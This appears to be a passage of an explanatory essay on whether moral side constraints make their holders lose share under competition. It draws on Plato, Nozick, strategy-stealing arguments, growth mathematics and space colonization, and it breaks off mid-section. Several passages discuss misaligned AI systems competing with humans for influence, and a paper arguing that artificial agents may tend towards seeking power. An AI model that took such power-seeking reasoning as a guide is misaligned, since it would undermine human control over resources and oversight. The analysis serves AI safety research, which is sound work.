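# Do moral scruples lose under competition? Side constraints as a competitive handicap

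## What does it mean for a moral scruple to be a competitive handicap?

A moral scruple, or side constraint, is a rule that forbids an agent to do a certain kind of act itself, even when the act would serve the agent's goals. People, firms, states and AI systems can all hold such rules. For example, a person may refuse to lie, or a state may refuse to annex its neighbours. The rule is a competitive handicap if its holder grows more slowly, earns less or is less safe than an otherwise identical rival that is free to do the forbidden act. If such handicaps persist, agents whose values include scruples may end up with a shrinking share of the world's resources and influence, whatever the merits of those values.

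### The question in Plato and Machiavelli

In the second book of Plato's *Republic* (fourth century BC), Glaucon asks Socrates to show that a just life is better than an unjust one. He compares an unjust man, so skilled that nobody catches him and with the highest reputation for justice, to a just man whom everyone thinks the worst of men. Glaucon says people commonly expect the unjust man to rule in the city, marry into any family he likes, trade to his own advantage, beat his opponents and grow rich enough to help his friends and harm his enemies. They expect the just man to be tortured and impaled. Glaucon asks which man is happier, but most of what he lists are things that rivals compete for.

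The argument he is reviving comes from Thrasymachus in Book 1 of Plato's *Republic*. Thrasymachus says that when a just and an unjust man dissolve a partnership, the unjust man comes away with more. The just man also pays more tax on the same income. In public office he neglects his own affairs, takes nothing from the treasury and makes enemies of his friends by refusing them unlawful favours.

Glaucon's version is a lopsided comparison, although it looks controlled. He takes the rewards of a good name from the just man and gives them to the unjust man. The thought experiment therefore shows how much of a handicap justice is in the worst case, not how much of one it is for an honest person whom others can at least sometimes tell from a crook.

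Niccolò Machiavelli made this case about rulers some nineteen centuries later. In chapter 15 of *The Prince*, he warned that a ruler who attends to what people ought to do and neglects what they actually do brings about his own ruin. He concluded that a prince must know how to do wrong, and use that knowledge or not as necessity requires. He was advising the prince to keep wrongdoing available as an option, not to make a habit of it, and he also told him to avoid the disgrace of any vice that would cost him his state. In another translation, Machiavelli expects the man who professes goodness in everything to come to grief "among so many who are not good", which leaves open how he would fare where most people are good.

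### What a side constraint is

The usual definition of a side constraint comes from Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which distinguishes two ways a moral view can take rights seriously. The first makes respect for rights a goal, so an agent should act to keep violations to a minimum, whoever commits them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". The second treats rights as limits on the agent's own acts, so the agent should choose whichever act best serves his goals among those that break no constraint. Suppose a mob, enraged by a crime, is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. He should do so if the goal is to minimize violations, because one violation would prevent many, but a side constraint forbids it because that violation would be his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's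 *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a simpler example, in which A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z.

Philosophers call rules of this kind agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the term to Derek Parfit, who contrasted moral theories that give all agents common aims with theories that give different agents different aims. "Let there be fewer lies" is a common aim, which anyone can work towards by any means, including lying. "Let me not lie" gives each agent a different aim, because each has to avoid telling lies of their own.

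This difference matters a great deal under competition. An agent that wants as few lies in the world as possible may lie to keep a habitual liar out of power, so it can use its rival's methods. A constrained agent may not lie even if it foresees that its honesty will hand power to people who will lie far more. A side constraint therefore rules out the most common argument for dropping a scruple in a contest, which is that somebody worse will win otherwise.

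How much a constraint handicaps an agent depends on its details, some of which Nozick left open. He declined to say whether constraints are absolute or give way when the alternative is a moral catastrophe. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, record both positions. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, while other thinkers let a constraint yield if nothing else will avert catastrophe. An agent whose constraint can yield is still at a disadvantage in ordinary years, but it need not accept ruin to keep its principles. Nozick also explored a weaker kind of rule, under which an agent may cross some of another person's moral boundaries without consent if it pays due compensation. Such a rule never sets the agent back on a given act by more than the compensation due.

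A ban on aggression does not require pacifism. Nozick's version permits force against a threat, even when the person who poses it is innocent. He did not settle the harder case of an aggressor that straps innocent people to the front of its tanks, so that nobody can hit the tanks without hitting them. If the defender's scruples forbid the shot, the aggressor can exploit those scruples to protect its tanks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI-driven growth might bring, describes a similar asymmetry in blackmail. A group that values many human lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so better blackmail technology favours callous groups. This handicap comes from what the group wants, so it would remain even if the group held no constraints.

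Five constraints bear most directly on long-run competition, and each leaves something different on the table for a rival:

- Lying: a seller who will not misstate a defect loses the sale to one who will.
- Conquest: a state declines to annex a weak neighbour with rich mines, and another state annexes it.
- Seizing unclaimed resources: a company leaves a stretch of seabed alone because it thinks nobody is entitled to take it, until a competitor does.
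- Exploitation: a factory owner refuses to use a famine to hire people at starvation wages, although they would accept, and so has higher costs than the factory next door.
- Creating servile minds: an AI developer will not build a mind designed to put its own interests last. Its rival sells one, and customers find it cheaper and less trouble.

### Share, and the ways to lose it

Share means the fraction of all resources or influence held by agents with given values. If constrained and unconstrained agents begin with 50 units each and grow to 60 and 90, the constrained agents are a fifth richer, but their share has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. Whether this should matter to them depends on what they want. Forty percent of a larger economy may be enough for agents with modest goals, but they will not win a vote or a war against agents who hold the other 60 percent. Competition here means any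 process in which agents contend for limited resources or influence and winning makes further winning easier. Examples include markets, wars, natural selection and the spread of ideas.

A scruple can lose share in four ways. The least dramatic is slow growth. Thrasymachus's just man leaves each partnership with a little less than his partner, so he has less to invest in the next one and falls behind even though nobody attacks him. Even a small gap can compound into a large one if nothing closes it.

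Conquest or outright elimination works faster, and growth figures are of little use in predicting it. Machiavelli's virtuous prince may govern a thriving city until the year he loses it. If a constraint does no damage in most years but is ruinous in one, any average taken before that year will make it look harmless.

Another mechanism is conversion by imitation, which Glaucon's brother Adeimantus describes. Clever young people hear from everyone that justice is honourable but hard, and that injustice is easy and mostly profitable. They conclude that they should look just but live unjustly. The scruple loses share without any property changing hands, because people who might have held it copy those who appear to be doing well without it.

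The last route is surrender under pressure, in which agents who accept the rule stop obeying it. In Glaucon's example, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon says a just man with such a ring would behave no better. The pressure on Gyges is temptation, but in business and politics it is more often the threat of ruin. This route is easy to miss in historical evidence because the agent survives. A firm that abandons its scruple in a bad year may flourish for a century afterwards, and anyone who counts surviving firms will wrongly record that the scruple survived too.

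The routes can also operate together. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a population that contains selfish people and conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate in the right conditions. People can act through a moral AI that rules out defection or an unconstrained AI that leaves the choice open. Because the moral AI commits its users to cooperating, it can sustain cooperation even where cooperators are too scarce to sustain it on their own. But the commitment also lets selfish people exploit those users. Selection then reduces the share of conditional cooperators, which shrinks demand for the moral AI until adoption eventually falls to zero.

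In one range of starting conditions, the population ends up with fewer conditional cooperators than it would have had if the moral AI had never existed. Selection works on conduct, so a cooperative preference that nobody acts on does not disadvantage its holder. Once the moral AI led holders to act on that preference, selection could work against them. This result comes from a model and depends on the selfish being able to exploit the committed. If cooperators could recognize and avoid selfish partners, the argument would be much weaker.

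### Harmful races and selection against a value

People who worry that competition destroys values often confuse two problems. One is the harmful race. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 if both keep their arsenals small and 1 if both build up, while a state that builds up alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by building up, so both do and each gets 1. An enforceable treaty to keep arsenals small would raise each state's payoff to 3, so both have a selfish reason to want one. A state that refuses to build up whatever its rival does gets 0, while the rival gets 4. It also loses its bargaining power, because the rival would gain from a treaty only if the state would otherwise build up.

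The other problem is selection against a value. Suppose the stronger state gets 4 from conquest whether or not its neighbour arms, and only 3 if both hold back. A treaty would leave it 1 worse off, so it has no reason to sign unless somebody compensates or forces it. The extreme case is an expansion maximizer, an agent that values growth and resource capture for their own sake. Two ordinary rivals racing to settle distant space might each burn most of the resources they reach to arrive first at the next place, and both would gladly agree to slow down and keep more. An expansion maximizer would refuse, because it doesn't regard the burned resources as a loss.

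Glaucon's account of where justice comes from contains both problems, the harmful race and selection. People find that suffering injustice harms them more than doing it benefits them. Since they cannot do it without suffering it, they end the race by agreeing neither to do it nor to suffer it. The selection problem begins with anyone strong enough to resist such an agreement, who Glaucon says would be mad to sign it.

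We can separate the cases by asking whether the unscrupulous rival would rather have the rule bind everyone, itself included, than bind nobody. As examples of races to the bottom, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes countries that accept environmental protections, or legal protections for digital beings, while countries without such qualms push ahead. The test may give different answers for the two examples. A country that pollutes suffers some of the damage itself, so it may want a treaty. But if it cares nothing for digital beings, it loses nothing by mistreating them, and a treaty would only raise its costs.

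### More options, or better treatment

Two opposed answers run through the whole dispute. On the first, more options always win. Let *A* be the set of acts open to an agent, *F* the acts in *A* that its constraint forbids, and *G*(*a*) the degree to which act *a* serves its goals. Then

best *G*(*a*) among acts in *A* but outside *F* ≤ best *G*(*a*) among all acts in *A*.

The best choice from a smaller set cannot beat the best choice from a larger one. The two sides do equally well when the most useful act is not forbidden, so many scruples are no handicap most of the time. But on this view a scruple can never help. Its holder also cannot match a rival move for move, because some of the moves are in *F*. This conflicts with the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with other values and equal resources can copy any strategy for gaining influence.

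The inequality is sound if *G* is fixed, meaning that everyone else behaves the same way whether or not the agent is constrained. According to the second answer, others do not behave the same way, and scruples benefit the agent because others reward them, by trading on better terms with people they can trust or by joining forces against people they cannot. Socrates gives an early version of this answer when he asks Thrasymachus whether a band of robbers could achieve anything if its members kept injuring one another. Thrasymachus admits that they could not.

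That reply is a weaker defence of scruples in general than it appears, because the robbers are fair to each other but go on robbing everybody else. The example supports restraint towards partners, who can walk away, but not towards victims who cannot retaliate. By this reasoning, honesty in trade is more likely to survive competition than a refusal to create servile minds, because a mind built to want to serve will not leave.

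Adeimantus also saw that people can reward only the justice they see, so those who seem just get the rewards, and a person who is just without seeming so bears only the burdens. Yet the ambitious youth in his speech concedes that wickedness is often hard to conceal, and plans to join secret brotherhoods and hire teachers of rhetoric to help him do it. Where others would punish a forbidden act if they knew of it, the unscrupulous agent stays ahead only as long as the benefits of the act outweigh the effort of hiding it and the punishment when hiding fails.

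## Why can a constrained agent not simply copy its rival's strategy?

If a method of gaining resources works for an agent with bad values, an agent with good values can presumably use the same method and put the resources to better use. Mathematicians use a related argument to prove that the second player in certain two-player games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could "steal" any strategy that provided one. AI safety researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano adapted the idea to contests over resources and influence.

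### Taylor's symmetry argument

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor considers *n* players who divide a prize of size 1. Each player chooses an action from the same set *A*. Player *i*'s share, *sᵢ*(*x*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*), depends on everyone's actions and on *x*, a fact about the world that the players may not know. Shares are never negative and sum to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares, so a player's identity doesn't affect its share.

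Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition and know the last player's strategy, which may be partly random. Each member can then use the same strategy, making any random choices independently. All 100 players then have the same expected share, so the coalition expects 99 percent of the prize. More generally, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation. It forms *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and every group copies the opponents. Any members left over can use any strategy, since their share cannot be negative.

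The guarantee is limited. It doesn't protect minorities, and Taylor describes a game in which any majority can take almost everything. A majority also doesn't always get a share in proportion to its size. Suppose five people each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller one. Two allies who pick different colours always make money together from the other three. Two of those three can copy the allies, but that leaves one player over. Copying is also harder in practice than in the model. As Taylor points out, the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so a coalition has to work out what its rival would do in the coalition's own position.

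Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the argument to AI. Suppose AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones control 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 percent. If humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, they should end up with 99 percent of the influence. This assumes that for any strategy the AI systems could use, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use the holder can decide later. Christiano listed eleven ways this assumption could fail, and explained in the comments that he meant it as a premise for other arguments rather than an established fact.

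The assumption that an agent can copy its rival's strategy is most convincing when the two differ only in what they will eventually do with their resources. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the interviewer imagines people who love gardens and cricket living beside an industrial swarm that cares only about growth. If the gardeners spend their time gardening, the swarm will overrun them. But they could build factories as fast as the swarm does, secure some territory and plant their gardens afterwards. Their love of gardens would not put them at a disadvantage, because until then they would behave exactly like the swarm.

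### Gardens can wait, constraints cannot

By contrast, a side constraint such as a rule against conquest governs how an agent acquires resources, so the agent cannot put off obeying it until the race is over. If the gardeners seize a neighbour's land to keep up with the swarm, they have already broken the rule, and nothing they plant there later will change that.

In Taylor's proof, the constraint blocks the copying step. If the rival sometimes commits a forbidden act, the constrained groups must substitute something else, and we can no longer infer their share from symmetry. Suppose 99 constrained groups face one unconstrained group of the same size, each group's share is proportional to what it gathers, and the best permitted substitute gathers 10 percent less. The unconstrained group then gets 1/(1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 1.11 percent, instead of 1 percent. The majority's loss in a single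 round is small, but it could be far larger if the forbidden act were a surprise attack on the other groups, because the attack would also reduce what they gather.

A constrained agent may be able to copy some of its rival's advantages but not others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries might outgrow democracies during an AI-driven industrial boom, either because they can sustain a higher savings rate or because they are more willing to ignore environmental regulations. A democracy could match the savings rate by consuming less now and more later. But if it regards the environmental regulations as moral limits, it would have to give them up to match the second advantage.

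Most of the failures on Christiano's list are unrelated to scruples. Some goals are easier to pursue because it is easier to check whether an AI system or institution is serving them, or because they are simple enough for allies to unite around. Other failures arise because the total value at stake is not fixed. A group may threaten to destroy value, or leave larger groups to provide public goods such as a lower risk of extinction. Humans also want things besides influence, such as staying alive.

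The eleventh failure, "Other preferences", covers side constraints. Christiano notes that agents may care about how they acquire resources, and that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. If the scruples are strong, he expects the assumption to fail unless a majority suppresses the unscrupulous. He considers impatience a milder problem. People who care less about the long term than AI systems do may give those systems a one-time advantage, but he thinks the basic argument survives. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humans of much of the future's potential value. A scruple may be worse than impatience, because it can put its holder at a disadvantage every time the forbidden act would be useful.

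Carlsmith also counts moral constraints among the ways the assumption can fail. His example in the ForeCast interview is an agent that will not lie, cheat or steal, facing one that will. He distinguishes this from strategies that cause the harms an agent cares about, such as a political system that is efficient because it exploits its workers. He also mentions expansion maximizers. His list includes having frail humans to protect, caring whether one's successors keep one's values, holding values that are hard to persuade others of, and stopping to reflect while rivals continue. An agent that dropped all its side constraints could still have all these other handicaps.

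### Why fewer options cannot help in a fixed world

The rule that a smaller set of acts never beats a larger one also holds when the agent is unsure what the rest of the world will do. Let *G*(*a*, *e*) be how well act *a* serves the agent's goals when the rest of the world, including other agents, is in state *e*. The agent does not know *e* but assigns a probability to each possible state. Assume these probabilities are the same whether or not the agent is constrained.

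Let *b* be the permitted act with the highest expected *G*. An unconstrained agent with the same goals can also choose *b*, so it can expect at least as much *G*. The argument still works if *a* stands for a lifelong plan instead of a single act, since the unconstrained agent can plan to behave forever as if it had the constraint.

The proof assumes that agents choose well. Someone who easily talks himself into convenient lies may do better with a flat rule against lying than by judging each lie on its merits. This benefit shrinks as the agent's judgement improves, so it gives a constrained agent little help against a rival that calculates accurately.

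The more important assumption is that nobody reacts to the constraint itself. *G* already includes reactions to the agent's acts. If customers reward honest dealing, an unconstrained seller can deal honestly and collect the same reward. But others may also behave differently because they know that an agent cannot or will not do something. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If somebody removes one driver's steering wheel and the other driver knows it, the other driver has to swerve, and the driver without a wheel wins. With the wheel in place, he could still have driven straight, but his opponent might have expected him to give way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes how Cortez burned his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers had no choice but to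 fight.

Similarly, the teaching site Game Theory 101 explains that extra information never hurts a lone decision-maker, who can ignore it, but can hurt a player with strategic opponents.

*How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* finds that in small games, losing an option usually helps the player who loses it less than a third of the time, and helps the other player half the time. This is discouraging for an agent worried about its share, since it can gain from its own constraint and still fall behind a rival that gains more. But the rival does not always gain. *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?* (Pei 2016) gives an example in which a player who may remove only a limited number of her opponent's actions does best to remove none. Figures for games in general may also be a poor guide to moral constraints, which mostly rule out acts that harm other people, giving those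 people a reason to welcome the constraints.

### Disliking the harm and refusing the act

Carlsmith's exploited workers show why we should not treat every moral concern as a side constraint. Suppose a slow plan yields 100 units of resources, while a fast plan yields 110 but exploits workers. Consider three agents:

- A patient agent cares only about the good it will do with its resources at the end. It takes the fast plan and keeps up with any rival.
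- A reluctant agent counts the workers' suffering as a loss. If it values that loss at 6 units, it takes the fast plan and keeps up, although by its own standards it has gained only 104. If it values the loss at 15, it prefers the slow plan and falls behind.
- A constrained agent refuses to exploit the workers, whatever the fast plan yields.

If the fast plan yields 200, the reluctant agent takes it even when it counts the suffering as a loss of 15. The constrained agent still refuses, and ends up with half as much as its rivals. On any one choice, the reluctant agent gives up no more resources than it thinks avoiding the harm is worth, but an absolute constraint puts no limit on how much the constrained agent can lose.

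Carlsmith points out in the ForeCast interview that an agent is in a weaker bargaining position than its rival if the most competitive strategy involves a loss by the agent's own values and the rival does not mind that loss. Both know that the agent would suffer more if the talks failed and each pursued that strategy.

Even a patient agent may be unable to copy its rival. Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a game between A and B that at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and both losing at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, but the button now gives B the 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has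 an even chance of winning.

B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, compared with 1.8 for pressing and 2 for surrendering. A therefore surrenders, although no moral rule forbids it to press the button. It loses because it would rather see B win than run a 40 percent risk of ruin, while B cares only about winning.

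Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that if people had aligned AI with their values, the contest over long-run resources would be close to fixed-sum, with a few exceptions such as technology that could destroy everything. Another participant in the discussion of Dai's game noted that only about two of Christiano's eleven failures depend on the prize not being fixed. Dai's game shows that an agent with no constraints can still lose to a more reckless rival, though it does not make constraints any less of a handicap.

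### Constraints that yield at high stakes

A threshold constraint, which gives way when the stakes are high enough, might limit how much an agent can lose by following a moral rule. Alexander and Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, give the example of a person who may not torture an innocent to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. The threshold can be the same for every wrong, or it can be higher for graver wrongs.

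A threshold for breaking rules limits the handicap on any single decision, provided it covers the kind of loss at issue, but it doesn't limit the total handicap. Suppose an agent will break a rule only when obeying it would mean losing at least 10 percent of its resources. It can turn down one chance after another to gain 5 percent and fall far behind a rival that takes them all, without ever reaching its threshold. The agent could count accumulated losses instead, but then the last small refusal before the limit would matter enormously, and the agent might end up telling a trivial lie because of everything it had lost by not telling earlier ones.

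The threshold at which a constraint gives way usually doesn't depend on the agent's own losses. In the philosophical examples the stakes are other people's lives. Losing share is not a catastrophe in itself, but it becomes one if the winner will do terrible things. A threshold therefore allows an argument that an absolute constraint excludes, which is that somebody worse will win otherwise. An agent that cares about the very long run might accept that argument almost every time, because even a small chance of influencing billions of future lives could outweigh a thousand present ones, and its constraint would then rarely restrain it.

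A neighbour who relies on a state's refusal to attack wants that refusal to hold in a crisis, but a crisis is when a threshold is most likely to release the state from it. The neighbour also has to guess where the threshold lies. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) describes Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are arbitrary additions made to save a theory from devastating counterexamples. If there is no principled reason to set the limit at a thousand lives instead of nine hundred, outsiders will struggle to predict it.

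Thresholds can even encourage manipulation. Alexander and Moore describe a case in which the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold. It might then be permissible to put one more person in danger, because that would justify killing an innocent person to save them all. A rival could similarly stage an emergency to make a constrained agent break its own rule.

With a sliding scale, the difference between the constrained and reluctant agents may disappear. Alexander and Moore note that such a view may recommend the same acts as a form of consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) that gives extra weight to wrongs the agent commits itself. The constrained agent would then be a reluctant one with an unusually strong dislike of doing the harm itself. It could compete better than an absolutist when the stakes were high, but others would have less reason to trust it in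 those cases.

### How often is the best act a forbidden one?

Christiano thinks human scruples are mostly compatible with defending oneself and acquiring resources. A state that will not annex its neighbours can still build factories and fortify its borders. His view is plausible for ordinary growth, but "mostly" is not very reassuring if one contest can settle all the later ones. An agent might have a permitted strategy as good as the forbidden one in 99 contests and still lose everything in the hundredth, where it has none.

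Carlsmith trusts the historical record less. He points out in the ForeCast interview that the evidence covers only a couple of hundred years and a few political and economic systems, so it may not support some people's hope that liberal societies are also the most competitive. Exploitation or deceit might bring a far greater advantage under a strategy that nobody has yet tried than under existing ones.

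He concedes that the size of the problem depends on the rival. An agent with bad values may also refuse to lie or may have vulnerable people to protect, and then neither side has an advantage in that respect. It would be astonishing if an agent with good values could match every conceivable rival, and its failure against one specially chosen opponent is little evidence of how it would fare against the rivals that will actually exist.

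*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that agents whose preferences are unknown might still tend towards power on balance. Some might be averse to seeking power as such, but without further information, they are just as likely to be attracted to it, and power is useful for so many other goals. The paper leaves open whether real AI systems will predictably have values that discourage them from seeking power.

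Carlsmith's concession is less reassuring when there are many rivals or when competition selects for ruthlessness. If half of a hundred rivals refuse to lie, an honest agent still faces fifty willing to lie, and if lying gives them an advantage, those fifty are the most likely to survive to the next round.

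## How much share does a small handicap cost in the long run?

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and the constrained group's wealth grows by 2 percent a year while its rival's grows by 3 percent. After a century, the constrained group is about 7 times richer and the rival about 19 times richer, so the constrained group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 percent to 27 percent. After 500 years its share is below 1 percent, even though it is about 20,000 times richer than at the start. Its own accounts would show growth every year, so the group would have to compare itself with its rival to notice the decline.

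### The share formula

Let the constrained group start with holdings *C* and the rival with *U*. The rival grows at a rate *g* and the constrained group at *g* − *d*, so *d* is the gap between them. After *t* years of continuous compounding, the constrained group holds *C* × e^((*g* − *d*)*t*) and the rival holds *U* × e^(*gt*). Dividing one by the other gives

ratio of constrained to unconstrained holdings = (*C*/*U*) × e^(−*dt*).

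If the handicapped competitor is *r* times the size of its rival, its share is *r*/(1 + *r*). If the two start equal and the handicapped one grows one percentage point a year more slowly, *r* after 100 years is e^(−1), or 0.37, which is a share of 27 percent. After 500 years it is e^(−5), or 0.0067, and the share is 0.7 percent.

The common growth rate *g* cancels out, so a boom that lifts both groups equally doesn't help the slower group keep its share. Only the product *dt* matters, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point reduces that share as much in a thousand years as a gap of a whole point does in a century.

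A head start delays decline less than one might expect. If a constrained group begins with 99 percent of everything and grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival, its share falls to half in about 460 years and to 1 percent in another 460. *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper on how long AI could keep institutions stable, argues that differences in values matter only when coalitions start out roughly equal, because new technology is unlikely to favour a powerless faction's values enough for it to defeat a dominant coalition with plenty of loyal AI agents. That is plausible for a sudden fight, but against a faction that grows faster, the majority is safe only if it acts during those centuries or if growth stops first.

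### Paying once and paying every year

A one-time cost lowers share only once. If a state gives up a tenth of its wealth to compensate people it has wronged, and then grows as fast as a rival that started out equally wealthy, its share of their combined wealth drops from 50 to 47.4 percent and stays there. If it instead kept the money but grew one percentage point a year slower than the rival, its share would fall to the same level in about ten and a half years and keep falling.

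A scruple can cause a single loss or a recurring one, depending on how often it applies. Returning a stolen province is a single loss, but refusing to mislead customers may cost a firm money every quarter. Delays fall in between, because a delay happens once but causes a larger loss when growth is fast. A group that pauses for a year while others grow at 3 percent ends up about 3 percent behind. If the economy doubles every year, the same pause leaves it with half of what an initially equal rival has, or a third of their combined total.

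This distinction between one-time and compounding losses holds only while growth is exponential. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI makes growth rates themselves rise with output. In its simplest model, a country's output is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. Larger economies therefore grow faster, and a one-time loss compounds. If one of two countries starts 10 percent smaller, it is less than half the leader's size by the time the leader has grown tenfold, and about 8 percent of the leader's size by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold.

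The model leaves out trade and copying. Countries that trade grow more like one large economy, and a laggard can adopt technologies that the leader worked hard to discover. Forethought considers copying a fairly convincing objection, since a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent it. Copying would help a constrained group less if its rival led by using technology in ways the group forbids itself.

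### A limited number of doublings

The formula gives alarming results partly because *t* can be as large as one likes. If resources are finite, it makes more sense to count doublings than years. Suppose the rival doubles its holdings *N* times before resources run out, while the constrained group grows more slowly by a proportion *p*. The constrained group doubles only *N*(1 − *p*) times, so from level starts

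final ratio = 2^(−*pN*).

If the constrained group grows 1 percent slower than its rival, then after the rival has doubled 100 times, the group is half the rival's size and holds one third of the total. If it grows only 0.1 percent slower, its share is about 48 percent. These gaps are proportional, so 1 percent slower than a growth rate of 3 percent is 2.97 percent, not 2 percent. A group that grew at 2 percent against 3 would be growing a third slower, and after its rival had doubled 100 times it would hold about one part in ten billion.

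| Constrained group grows slower by | 10 doublings | 30 doublings | 100 doublings | 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.8% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 48.3% | 44.8% | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.1% | practically nothing |

*Final share of the constrained group, from level starts, by the number of times its rival doubles.*

A hundred doublings is a reasonable guess at what physics allows. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so going from all of Earth's sunlight to all of the Sun's output takes about 30 doublings. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything sent from here to reach them, and *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Going from one star to that many takes another 71 doublings.

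Expansion between stars, however, cannot keep doubling at a steady rate. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilization has reached grows at most with the cube of time. In that phase a handicap means lower speed, and its effect depends on where the rivals are heading. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, points out that a wave of colonists moving at less than 79 percent of another's speed reaches less than half the volume. By the same rule, a civilization that is 1 percent slower reaches only 3 percent less volume, provided nobody blocks it.

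If the two are racing for the same stars, the result is far more lopsided. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) imagines two groups that start from the same place at the same time, can see each other's plans and cannot take resources the other has already claimed. The group with more resources sends faster probes to every target and takes them all, unless the other surprises it. He calculates that over a billion light-years, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion arrives about a year earlier.

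### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run consequences of AI, asked how large the speed difference would have to be. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible, and create little welfare or even negative welfare.

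Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. They can expand at close to top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start using resources for good lives. Until then, their values only require them to carry a little extra information. A self-replicating probe already has to carry an AI system, star maps and a huge library of technology. Instructions about what to do after the expansion might add a billionth to that data, and could be as simple as an order to obey later messages.

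The data is in turn a small part of a probe's mass compared with its engines, shielding and factories. Shulman therefore supposed that the instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99. At close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive about four days late.

In Sandberg's race, with perfect information and no accidents, a four-day lag would be enough to lose everything. Shulman replies that the journey would be much less predictable. Uneven distances between stars, meteorite impacts and radiation from supernovae would change arrival times by far more than a trillionth, so the Eudaimonians and the Locusts would each reach some places first.

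He accepted that any penalty would be too much if open territory went on forever. Suppose the civilizations start 10 light-years apart and the penalty is one part in a trillion. The Locusts would gain 10 light-years on the Eudaimonians after travelling 10 trillion light-years. After a trillion trillion, they would be a trillion light-years ahead and could enclose the Eudaimonians completely. But the accelerating expansion of the universe limits travel to some 15 billion light-years, measured by today's distances, and gaining even the first 10 light-years would require travelling hundreds of times farther than that.

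Shulman also had to explain why Eudaimonian probes wouldn't gradually evolve into Locusts. Living things make many copying errors, and selection can favour any error that speeds up reproduction, but digital systems can compare copies and correct mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman later co-wrote, explains that the chance that random damage will change most copies of a piece of data falls exponentially with the number of copies. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

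Error correction requires copies that fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the copies inside it, so a civilization would have to store them far apart. Error correction also doesn't stop a colony from deliberately rewriting its values.

Finally, he considers that Locusts might take apart whole solar systems for a tiny chance of helping a probe at the frontier. The Eudaimonians would match them at first if the extra speed gained more resources than it used up. But as galaxies are settled, fewer remain to race for, so extra speed becomes less valuable, and those who want to use resources have no reason to burn the last of them for speed.

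The argument assumes the Eudaimonians start with comparable technology, keep their values for billions of years, and can hold what they settle. It also assumes they are willing to do whatever the fastest route requires. Their final values allow this because they can postpone creating happy lives until the race is over, as with the gardens in Carlsmith's example.

The Eudaimonians cannot postpone obeying a side constraint, and it may slow them at every stop. Suppose they will not dismantle planets that carry primitive life, and finding other materials takes an extra year at each stop. If they stop every million light-years, they make 10,000 stops in 10 billion light-years and arrive 10,000 years late. This slows them by about one part in a million, a million times the penalty Shulman estimated. They would still lose almost nothing in directions where they had no competitors. In a direct race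 for the same galaxies, they could lose nearly everything, because random delays are much less likely to outweigh a lag of 10,000 years than one of four days.

### Hanson's wildfire and the price of speed

The economist Robin Hanson had reached a much bleaker conclusion in his 1998 paper. He assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled "oases", such as stars, so the first to arrive gets them. He also assumed that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently and that colonization continues long enough for selection to dominate at the frontier.

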